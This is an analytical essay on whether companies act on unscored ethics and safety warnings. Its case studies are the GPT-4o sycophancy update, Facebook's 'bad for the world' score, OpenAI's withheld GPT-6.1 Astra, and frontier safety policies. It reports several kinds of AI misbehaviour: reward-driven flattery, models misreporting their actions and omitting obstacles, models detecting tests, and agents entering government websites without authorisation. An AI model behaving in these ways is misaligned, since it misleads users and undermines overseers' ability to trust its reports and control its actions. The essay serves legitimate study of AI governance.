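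### The fairness metric that nobody acted on

At some companies, ethics staff managed to build fairness metrics into the platform engineers used for A/B tests, so that anyone testing a change automatically saw its effect on fairness beside its effect on the business. One respondent who had worked on such a metric told Ahlawat and colleagues that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another". This suggests that scoring a concern so that it can be compared with gains in users or revenue may not be enough to get it acted on.

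This is the strongest evidence in the interviews for the rival explanation, that ethics staff lose because they lack authority. The concern was now specific, timely, and visible without reading a memo. Suppose a test shows a 1.2% rise in time spent on the platform, while the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups widens from four points to seven. The engineer can see both results on one screen. If her quarterly target includes only time spent, she can understand both results and still meet her target by launching the change.

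The case is also evidence against the prediction that a company gives a harm more attention once it measures it. It doesn't refute that prediction, because the respondent didn't say how often teams had ignored the metric or what they had done about fairness before they had one. They may have ignored every fairness problem before the metric and only most of them afterward. Ahlawat and colleagues recommend that companies track how often they approve a change even though a bias metric has crossed its threshold, which would settle the question. If a company also recorded how often it overruled similarly serious written objections, it could compare the two rates.

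At a company with well-defined ethical guidelines and release procedures, an applied scientist learned before a major launch that the product would ship in three months whatever the ethics team found. Ahlawat and colleagues noticed that staff had much more control over measuring a problem than over fixing it. Measuring a problem could be done without interfering with a product team's goals, whereas fixing it might delay the launch or remove a feature the team wanted to sell.

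Several respondents accepted this arrangement. They saw their job as providing information and thought product managers should make the final decision, because a model also had to be useful and affordable. Someone with that view might not call it a failure if a manager considered a metric but did not act on it.

People with authority, however, could win without a score. One respondent said that a single lawyer calling something a legal requirement would override any amount of disagreement from executives. The lawyer's opinion still relied partly on a common metric, because a fine or a lawsuit costs money, but she did not have to calculate the expected loss before anyone would listen.

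Ethics staff themselves briefly gained this kind of power during crises such as elections, unrest or scandals, when companies let them change models in ways that product teams would normally have resisted. Their expertise had not changed, but executives now wanted to hear from them. This is close to the comparison needed to separate the effect of authority from the effect of numbers, except that a crisis also makes the harm more visible and more expensive.

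Red teamers in China described the opposite experience. One group faked weather disasters to test a forecasting system and found a way into the software behind it. According to a member of the team, the defending engineers could not close the gap, and the organisation's leaders furiously ordered the group to stop. Another tester's boss hinted on the fifth day of an exercise that the defenders should win. In one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers.

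A successful break-in is convincing without a percentage, so the lack of a number can't explain these leaders' reactions. Eleven of Ren and colleagues' respondents said that testing began only after the software had been built, when a serious finding would force expensive changes. The leaders understood the findings well enough to see how much acting on them would cost.

Companies often grant authority through metrics. A product manager has power partly because she is responsible for a number that executives watch. An ethics metric without a target or an owner lacks that backing, however prominently the testing platform displays it. The advice to Dave was to have the chief executive choose the number, so that he would get the metric and the backing together.

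### Whether later studies confirm the picture

Research up to 2025 supports the complaint about priorities but also shows that companies have considerably changed how they organise the work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 reported that companies gave ethics work a lower priority than other AI development. That count is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the studies asked similar people similar questions, and researchers who have read earlier work may ask about the same problems.

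Since 2023, studies have described more specialised jobs, more routine fairness testing and more review before release. Vaast interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and they felt that their field had begun to take AI ethics more seriously. But practitioners in studies from 2024 and 2025 still said that short deadlines forced them to do superficial checks instead of deeper analysis.

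At some companies, managers judged certain employees partly on the quality of their documentation. Under the multitask model, rewarding documentation should protect it from competition with other rewarded tasks. Deng and colleagues found that the reward kept people working on documentation despite the labour involved. But practitioners also worried that documentation could become a form to fill in for compliance rather than an occasion to think about harm. A company can easily check that a document exists and has no blank sections, but it is much harder to check whether the author thought hard about it.

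For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), a study of one technology organisation, researchers sat in on eleven governance and project meetings in 2023 and four working sessions between a data scientist and a member of the governance team, so the study relied less on memory than most. They had planned to improve the organisation's templates, checklists and audits for responsible AI (RAI), but came to think that staff's resistance to using such tools was a more urgent problem than the tools themselves. It is hard to attribute that resistance to a lack of numbers, although engineers may also resist a checklist because their targets reward something else.

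The experiments on quantification fixation left open whether specialists trust numbers more than words. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. An interviewee who worked in industry complained of an "obsession with a single metric" and called the usual scales from 0 to 100 arbitrary. Another technical researcher thought that qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than figures.

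In the survey, however, researchers were about as keen to do qualitative studies of people as quantitative ones, and they named lack of time as the biggest obstacle to such work. About 71% of them worked in universities. Their answers suggest that some technical specialists distrust written evidence for reasons unrelated to rank, but do not show how common this distrust is among the people who approve launches.

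None of these studies compares companies that use many launch metrics with otherwise similar companies that use few. Staff interviewed at a company that uses many dashboards will naturally talk about dashboards, but staff at a company without them might lose just as many arguments. Even a comparison between companies could mislead if, as Porter's argument implies, the weakest teams adopt the most metrics. Of the 161 studies in Deng and colleagues' review, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments.

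### Staff at the developers of frontier models

Most of this evidence comes from large, established technology companies. Eighteen of Ahlawat and colleagues' 26 respondents worked for companies with at least 80,000 employees, and many worked on systems that rank posts or target advertising. Deng and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as places where researchers still need to study this work. The pace of development there may produce different problems, and a company whose main product is a general-purpose model can't easily leave that model's safety to a distant department.

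Surveys and interviews with staff at these companies have mostly been about whistleblowing. The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a podcast episode with the founder of a nonprofit that supports insiders, describes the organisation's survey of employees at frontier developers. Most respondents did not know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy. About half were not confident they could tell whether something they had observed was a serious cause for concern.

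That doubt could stop an assessment before anyone writes it down. An employee who isn't sure whether a model's behaviour is dangerous may wait for a test result, and if no such test exists, she may wait indefinitely. The survey had no question about whether a number would have made respondents more confident, so this link to launch metrics is only a possibility. One insider quoted in *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures.

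Former staff have also spoken publicly, though more about priorities and secrecy than about metrics. Jan Leike, who jointly led an OpenAI team researching how to control much more capable AI, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. His complaint supports the explanation based on authority and resources, since he was a senior researcher at a company with plenty of ways to measure its models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recounts that later in 2024, current and former employees of frontier companies signed an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI.

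AIWI, the nonprofit behind the survey, counted sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders took safety concerns to journalists anonymously. One concerned a Pentagon request that Anthropic lift its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Such disclosures show that some employees strongly disagree with their company's decisions or with demands made on it, but they rarely show what information a launch committee had or whether a warning would have been more influential if it had included a number.

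Employees who stay have reasons to say less. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that staff may censor themselves even with outside reviewers the company has invited. They may fear breaking a confidentiality agreement, and a launch that raises the company's value can benefit everyone who works there. Interviewers who promise anonymity reduce some of that fear, but employees still gain if the launch goes well.

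## Launch decisions on public record

Outsiders rarely learn what a company knew when it approved a model. OpenAI's account of the April 2025 GPT-4o update is an exception because the company described its evidence and its reason for going ahead. OpenAI had a motive to present the episode as an honest mistake, so journalists' reporting and the company's later launches are useful checks on its account.

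### What changed in the GPT-4o update

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o since putting it into ChatGPT in May 2024, mostly to change its personality and make it more helpful. In the last stage of training, engineers used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote replies to a prompt, software rated them, and training made highly rated replies more likely. The rating combined several reward signals, such as whether a reply was correct, whether it was safe and whether users liked it.

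For the April update, engineers added a reward signal based on clicks on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. They also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of a user's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when they tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement).

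An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. A user writes that he is leaving his job to sell something nobody seems to want. The main reward signal gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering reply 0.6. The signal for pleasing users gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If *w* is the weight on pleasing users, training will favour flattery when

0.6 + 0.9*w* > 0.8 + 0.3*w*, which means *w* > 1/3.

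Suppose three changes each effectively add 0.15 to *w*. The candid reply still ranks first with one or two of them, but all three bring *w* to 0.45, and the flattering reply ranks first. An engineer who tested each change separately would have found nothing wrong.

Lambert suspects that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict the clicks, and that this reward was easy for GPT-4o to exploit. He thinks reinforcement learning with several rewards always optimizes the simplest one.

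The company then used the same kind of click to judge the A/B test, so a model that had learned to earn approval by flattering people would probably do well in the test too. Although the test was evidence that users liked the update, it did little to rule out damage from the new reward signal.

### What each check found

The offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. None of the launch evaluations tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged it.

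OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the company says nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing. Some expert testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Others said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI said it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because trial users had responded positively, but later called this the wrong decision and concluded that the testers had noticed something its other evaluations and metrics had missed.

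This is the clearest public case of decision-makers knowing about an assessment and giving more weight to numbers. But "slightly off" could have meant something as minor as too many exclamation marks, so the case is a poor test of how OpenAI treated a clearly described harm that had no score. It also can't show whether the company would have heeded a sycophancy score, because no one had one to weigh against the user ratings.

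OpenAI also expected the update's changes to be subtle, so it didn't announce them in advance. If managers ask for stronger reasons to stop a routine update than to stop a major new model, vague unease would count for less here than it might have before the launch of GPT-5.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, collects examples that users reported. One user told the model he had stopped taking his medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls, and it replied that it was proud of him for speaking his truth. Another reported that after an hour of conversation the model insisted he was a messenger from God.

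By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Users' anecdotes did not show how often the problem occurred, but they were specific and public. OpenAI lists user feedback among the signals it monitored that weekend but does not explain which signal was decisive.

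### The internal debate

Press reporting suggests that the testers' warning was more precise than OpenAI's account implies. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025), by Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries in The New York Times, draws on interviews with current and former employees. In the A/B test, users preferred replies from the candidate, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back each day. But the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off. A member of the team told the reporters that it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Colleagues set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

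Both accounts could be true. Staff may have discussed sycophancy in a chat channel while the formal test results recorded only a problem with tone. In that case, the most important detail did not reach the people deciding. Alternatively, employees interviewed months later may have remembered their worries as clearer than they had been.

The newspaper's detail about users returning daily also makes the motive harder to identify. OpenAI's account fits a company that trusted numbers too much, but a company that wanted people to use its product more often would have made the same choice, even if the testers had supplied a score.

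Lambert rejects the suspicion that OpenAI flattered users on purpose, though he says many respected people in AI share it. People who train model behaviour at several companies told him that they did not consider user retention at all. That may well be true, but the executives who approve launches may still consider it.

OpenAI staff gave technical explanations. Georgetown Law cites Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour, who said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback from users. Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on the model's design, said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. A badly worded instruction might explain part of the flattery, and OpenAI could fix it much faster than retrain the model.

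In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that OpenAI squeezed safety testing of the original GPT-4o into one week in May 2024 to launch before a Google announcement. They also allege that Sam Altman, the chief executive, overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming. OpenAI has denied responsibility for the death. If the allegations are true, the staff were denied more time because of a deadline and a superior's decision, and it is not clear that a better metric would have helped them.

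The former officials at Georgetown listed what outsiders still did not know in July 2025, including who had authorised the April update and what score would have counted as a failure. Without knowing who authorised it, outsiders cannot tell whether a senior person sided with the testers. This matters for the rival explanation because a senior objector overruled on the basis of user ratings would be much stronger evidence of the metrics' influence than a junior one.

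### What became of OpenAI's promise

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to block launches over qualitative signals even when the metrics looked good. It also committed to explicitly approving model behaviour before each launch, giving hands-on testing more weight, letting volunteers try some models early, and adding sycophancy tests to its launch review.

OpenAI publishes scores from its new sycophancy tests, so outsiders can follow the results. Its August 2025 safety report for GPT-5 listed less sycophancy among the model's significant advances. On the company's offline test, where a lower score is better, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest version of GPT-4o. OpenAI also measured sycophancy in early A/B tests, where it fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. In April, the company had trial users' ratings but no measure of sycophancy to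 consider alongside them.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (October 2025) describes an update for which the company consulted more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI reported that the update reduced undesirable replies in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80%. The company also created two new test sets, one for emotional reliance and one for mental health. A language model grades each reply, and the score is the share of replies that don't break the relevant policy.

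The experts' judgement therefore influenced the product directly, and OpenAI also turned part of the subject into a test that it can run without them. The score will have replaced their judgement if the company no longer consults such experts before later launches. Their involvement was unusually broad for a model update.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October of that year Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and circulated a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November. For the next model, GPT-5.2, it reported large improvements on suicide and self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, all areas in which GPT-5.1 had scored lower.

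OpenAI released GPT-5.1 despite its weaker scores. It had a reasonable defence, since these tests use deliberately hard cases and a small drop might mean little for most users. Still, emotional reliance had moved from research into the launch review, and a worse result on it did not stop the release, much as engineers could see the fairness metric and ignore it.

By late 2026 OpenAI's tests had multiplied further. The safety report for GPT-6 Astra has sections on simulated mental health conversations, on coding deception and on a broken search tool, though none of its sections on safety, health or alignment has sycophancy in its title. OpenAI may score it under another heading. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, adds sections called MentalHealthBench and Blocker Deception. ("Blocker" here seems to mean an obstacle that a model meets in its work.)

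There is much less evidence that OpenAI has kept the other half of the promise. It does not appear to have publicly identified any launch that it stopped because of qualitative signals while the metrics looked good, though two decisions come fairly close.

In March 2026 OpenAI indefinitely postponed an "adult mode" that would have let ChatGPT hold erotic conversations. According to The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026), advisers had warned that the feature could become a "suicide coach", and staff had objected to the risks to mental health. The advisers' warning described a harm but did not estimate how often it would occur. OpenAI also knew that its age-checking system made too many errors, investors had doubts, and the company was moving away from speculative consumer products. The warning may have been decisive, or it may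 have been one more reason to drop a project that had lost its supporters.

In the other decision, OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 over possible critical cyber capabilities. Axios reported that OpenAI had run internal evaluations first, and that it also paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. The scores did not settle the question, so people had to decide under uncertainty, and they chose caution. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act "if we felt" that capabilities were outstripping safety.

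OpenAI says in its account of Astra's development that it paused some frontier training for two weeks after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. Cautious staff can support their concerns by pointing to an incident that outsiders can see, which the GPT-4o testers could not do.

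### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

A month later OpenAI decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026, The Wall Street Journal) reported that the company had been aiming for an October launch.

Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor on both faults, deception and exceeding its instructions. The newer model was less honest with users about which actions it had taken, and it sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

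Both scores and judgement contributed to the decision. Zeff reported that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing and that the model had performed poorly on alignment tests. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, also attributed the decision to researchers' concerns. Their reports don't establish whether the concerns or the poor scores came first. A researcher might have noticed the model lying about its work and then looked at the scores, or she might have seen the scores and then read the transcripts.

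Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which sounds like a pass mark, but Beaumont quotes no figure. Jain also spoke of balancing the model's greater persistence against its unauthorised behaviour, which sounds more like a trade-off.

OpenAI's release of its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1, suggests that its launch standard left room for judgement. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the safety report in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1 for similar dishonesty. A worse result on one kind of deception was evidently not enough by itself to stop a launch, so somebody must have decided that this one was small enough or that other safeguards covered it.

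Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these reports in detail, does not think the similar scores are reassuring. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, so its scores may overstate its safety. He argues that level scores on a test that is becoming less reliable mean that safety is getting worse. If he is right, OpenAI needs human judgement to interpret its results even for the harms that it scores.

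With GPT-6.1 Astra, the researchers' concerns agreed with the alignment scores, but those scores conflicted with the capability scores, and OpenAI gave priority to alignment. The case therefore does not test the promise OpenAI made in 2025, which concerned cases in which qualitative signals conflicted with the metrics.

The circumstances also made caution easier. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. Altman was calling for a slowdown, and AI executives were due at the White House the day after the announcement. A company under that scrutiny has strong reasons not to release a model its own researchers distrust. OpenAI also gave up less by withholding the model because it expected its next models to be even more capable.

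Deception by an agent also hurts the product, because a customer who pays for a model to fix her software wants to know whether it did. By contrast, many people enjoyed the flattery in the GPT-4o update, at least during a short trial, so the harm showed up in the metrics as success.

In a smaller episode before the GPT-6.2 launch, a test score led OpenAI to change a model quickly. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested early versions for OpenAI and described the work in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With the external filters switched off, one version rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October. OpenAI sent updated versions on 6 November, and the corrected model refused every request in that test.

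SecureBio was an outside tester, and nothing in its report suggests it could have vetoed the release. But it had a repeatable test, and OpenAI could fix the problem within days. Every version with full safeguards had always refused such requests, so the fix added a second layer of protection without removing anything ordinary users wanted. A finding that required a three-month delay would have tested SecureBio's influence more.

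### Facebook's "bad for the world" score

Facebook had a score for harm in 2020, but the score did not protect users from a trade-off. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Kevin Roose, Mike Isaac and Sheera Frenkel, The New York Times, 2020) reports that Facebook asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, and found that posts seen by many people were more likely to be rated bad. Employees trained a model to predict which posts users would rate bad, then tested a news feed that ranked those posts lower.

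In the first experiment, people saw fewer of the posts but also opened Facebook less often. Executives closely watched the number of visits, which the company called sessions. The team then tried a version that demoted more posts but less strongly. This left more of the objectionable material in the feed but did not reduce sessions, and Facebook approved it.

Users did get a somewhat better feed than before, so the result was not simply a defeat for the harm score. The score let engineers search for a version that reduced harm without reducing sessions, which they could hardly have done with a memo about civility. This supports the prediction that companies can give a harm more attention once they count it.

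It also made the harm easier to trade off against usage. Suppose, with invented figures, that the strong version cut views of bad posts by 20% and sessions by 0.3%, while the mild version cut views of bad posts by 8% and left sessions unchanged. Under a compensatory rule, a large enough reduction in harm could justify losing some sessions. By choosing the mild version, Facebook acted as though it would accept no loss of sessions. The harm score could influence the decision only after the feed had passed something like a blocking check on sessions. Two experiments can't establish that Facebook always followed this rule, but they show why it matters which metric can block a launch.

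The same newspaper report describes a better test of authority. Facebook also scored news publishers on the quality of their journalism, but the scores normally had little influence on the feed. A few days after the US presidential election in November 2020, with false claims of fraud spreading, Mark Zuckerberg agreed to give them more weight temporarily. The feed changed because the chief executive decided that existing scores should count for more, although a crisis had also made the harm more pressing.

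### How the cases compare

| Decision | Measure of the harm beforehand | Who could block | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's feed, 2020 | A predicted "bad for the world" rating | Managers who watched sessions | Facebook approved the milder version |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | None for sycophancy | OpenAI's decision-makers, unnamed; the testers could only advise | OpenAI launched it, then withdrew it within days |
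| GPT-5.1, November 2025 | Scores for emotional reliance and mental health | OpenAI's decision-makers, unnamed | OpenAI launched it with lower scores |
| Adult mode, March 2026 | Error rates for age checks; none for the advisers' main fear | OpenAI's decision-makers; advisers and staff could only object | OpenAI postponed it indefinitely |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Alignment tests, including deception | OpenAI, whose head of safety systems explained the decision | OpenAI did not release it |
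| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Refusal rates from an outside tester | OpenAI; no public sign that the tester had a veto | OpenAI corrected the model and launched it |

Harm scores did not reliably stop launches. GPT-6.1 Astra failed on its alignment scores, but GPT-5.1 launched despite weaker scores for emotional reliance. Facebook weakened a change that would have further reduced a measured harm. The postponement of adult mode suggests that an unscored harm can help stop a product, although there were also other pressures.

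How much a company stood to lose by acting seems to explain the outcomes about as well as whether the harm had a score. OpenAI made the quick repair that SecureBio's finding required. Strongly demoting bad posts would have reduced visits to Facebook for as long as the change lasted. OpenAI gave up a launch when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but it had a successor on the way and was under public pressure to slow down. This supports the view that companies weigh harms against their interests, whatever form the evidence takes.

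The GPT-4o update fits that view less well. OpenAI could have delayed it for a week or two to investigate with little downside, since the existing model worked and the company regarded the changes as subtle. The decision-makers still gave more weight to the trial users' ratings than to the testers' unease. OpenAI may not have wanted to put off a hoped-for increase in daily users. But because a short delay had so little downside, quantification fixation, the tendency to favor whichever attribute has a number, remains a plausible part of the explanation.

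Alignment's formal role at OpenAI also changed between the two cases. In April 2025 the company used its deception scores mainly to track progress. By September 2026 it had what it calls a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". Because better tests and a stronger rule arrived at about the same time, comparing the GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 decisions cannot separate their effects. The comparison is weaker still because deception threatens a company in ways that flattery does not.

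### What public cases leave out

These decisions became public for reasons mostly unrelated to how typical they are. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o launch because users saw it go wrong. If a tester had persuaded her manager to delay the update and retrain the model, the public would have seen perhaps only a slightly later release. Warnings that a company rightly overrules also leave little trace, because nothing goes wrong.

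When a company heeds a warning, the warning is more likely to become public if it has a score, because the company can publish the failed test and the improved result in a safety report. The invented figures below show how much this could distort the record. In this example, a company receives 60 similarly serious warnings, half with scores and half without, and treats both kinds the same way.

| | Warnings with a score | Warnings without a score |
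|---|---|---|
| Received | 30 | 30 |
| Heeded | 12 | 12 |
| Overruled | 18 | 18 |
| Heeded, and the public finds out | 6 | 0 |
| Overruled, and the public finds out | 2 | 3 |
| Share heeded among public cases | 75% | 0% |

Someone who read only the public cases would conclude that the company heeds warnings expressed in numbers and ignores those expressed in words, when it had heeded 40% of each. Selective disclosure could also hide a real difference, for example if a company announced the one hunch it respected and not the twenty it dismissed.

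Publicised cases are still good evidence about what can happen. The GPT-4o launch shows that a company can know experienced testers are uneasy about a model and release it anyway because users like it. GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a leading developer will sometimes give up a more capable model over its behaviour. Facebook's experiment shows that measuring a harm does not guarantee that a company will act on it. None of these cases shows how often companies heed either kind of warning.

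To estimate that rate, a researcher would need every serious warning from a series of launches, including warnings of harms that never happened. She would want to know how serious each warning seemed at the time, whether it had a score, who raised it, what the company would have given up by acting on it, and what the company did. OpenAI has promised to approve model behaviour explicitly before every launch, and that process could routinely produce most of these records if staff write down their hunches as well as the scores.

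## How safety policies and published reports treat unscored judgement

Companies don't publish the records that such a study would need, but several publish the rules they follow when a model might be too dangerous to release. These rules show what evidence decision-makers must consider and who has the final say, but not whether anyone read a memo closely or changed their mind because of it.

The safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind deal with extreme harm. OpenAI's threshold is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The harm from a chatbot that flatters its users falls well below that threshold. Anthropic leaves such harms to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. A company may well give experts' opinions more weight when it assesses catastrophic risks than when it prepares a routine update.

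### Who decides, and on what evidence

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, relies mainly on written argument and doesn't set a test score that a model must stay below. It names dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. For each one, Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their models won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely.

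Every three to six months, Anthropic's specialists write a Risk Report on the company's models. They include test results, but must also state whether the company thinks the benefits justify the risks, and why. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what to do with the models.

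Neither the specialists nor their colleagues can overrule those two. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint directors, normally hear about the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway. The Trust can also demand a review by outside experts, who have no veto.

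Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which the company still used to classify GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, staff first run automated tests and compare the results with warning scores they set in advance. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, then judges whether the model has reached a dangerous level. It bases that judgement on all the evidence, including how reliable the tests are, rather than on the scores alone.

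The scores can still determine how much judgement follows. If none of them reaches its warning level, the group may end the assessment. If it wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as red teaming by experts or a laboratory study. A model might do badly on an automated biology test but give a visiting virologist unusually good advice. The group may learn of that advice only if staff add a note to the test results, or if it asks for a deep dive despite the low score. The group only advises leadership, whose decision the board can reverse.

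Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. Staff use tests to get early warning that a model is approaching one of these levels. Google DeepMind (2025) said it also makes holistic assessments, which include an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis of the April 2026 version, criticises the company for a thin section on governance and for relying on internal judgement with little accountability to outsiders.

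| Company | Role of thresholds | Role of argument and judgement | Final say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dangerous capabilities, described mostly in words, call for stronger protections | A Risk Report must explain why the company thinks it can go ahead | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes the board and the Trust as well |
| OpenAI | Test scores warn that a model may have reached the High or Critical level | The Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence and can request expert studies | Leadership, unless the board reverses its decision |
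| Google DeepMind | Tests warn that a model may be near a Critical Capability Level | Staff assess all the evidence and decide whether the risk is acceptable | Internal bodies |

At all three companies people have to interpret the scores, which is evidence against the idea that launches depend on scores alone. It is weaker evidence about whether metrics displace unscored harm assessments, because a committee can follow a rule to consider everything and still give most of its attention to the scores.

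### Why Anthropic moved away from preset tests

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, depended much more on preset levels. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The company also committed to testing every three months and to leaving a sixfold margin of scale between its current models and dangerous ones.

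Anthropic concluded in 2024 that testing every three months had forced teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly and improving their methods, and its 2024 policy lengthened the interval to six months. In its public log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that one round of tests finished three days late because staff were improving the tests. Some tests also left out basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model.

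This is a company's own account of an effect Espeland and Stevens' theory predicts, in which effort moves towards whatever a rule makes visible. The date of a test is easier to check than the quality of its design, which takes an expert to judge. Lack of time explains the problem just as well, though, and Anthropic's remedy was to allow more time. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by the person who led the 2026 rewrite, contains the broader complaint that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work.

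The 2024 policy also replaced preset tests with a written case that a model was far enough from a dangerous level. Anthropic reasoned that preset tests could miss new risks or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still used the levels, and allowed the company to release a model that was far enough below the next level or had the required safeguards in place.

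In February 2026, when it announced its current approach, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so staff could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But a model that answers questions about viruses can't necessarily guide a novice through weeks of laboratory work. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such trials take so long that stronger models appear before they finish.

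Anthropic has kept one threshold that looks numerical, for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. A model can reach it by doubling the rate of progress. If computing power and efficiency normally improve ninefold each year, doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) rather than an 18-fold one. Staff must also judge whether automation is a plausible cause of the doubling.

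The company clarified this definition in April 2026 and revised it again in July. Staff had asked about a case in which AI greatly sped up research but other sources of progress dried up, so the overall rate stayed the same. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't cross the threshold, and conceded that the threshold had been difficult to apply. Somebody still has to judge how fast research would have gone without AI.

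In the same February rewrite, Anthropic dropped its promise to keep its models acceptably safe whatever its competitors did. It argued that if careful companies stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It now commits to delaying only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. With the larger role for judgement, any further loosening may be harder to detect, because a company that accepts a slightly worse argument may not leave the public trace that weakening a published limit would. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment, and it thinks third parties should ultimately decide.

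Anthropic noted in February that governments had been slow to act on AI safety, so it faced less outside pressure over its choice of evidence than the Army engineers Porter describes. From Porter's account of distrusted experts, one might otherwise expect stricter numbers from a company under so much scrutiny.

### Why OpenAI tracked some dangers and not others

OpenAI's April 2025 revision gave measurement a larger role. OpenAI would test for a danger before each major release only if the danger was plausible, severe, new, either immediate or impossible to remedy, and measurable. A danger was measurable if OpenAI could build or adopt tests that closely tracked the potential for harm.

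OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from the list to a second one, for dangers that needed more research. It explained that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting, and it cited physical barriers such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. The obstacle to measurement was therefore one of several reasons OpenAI watched an enormous harm less closely. It still trained its models to refuse requests for help with these weapons and tested the refusals.

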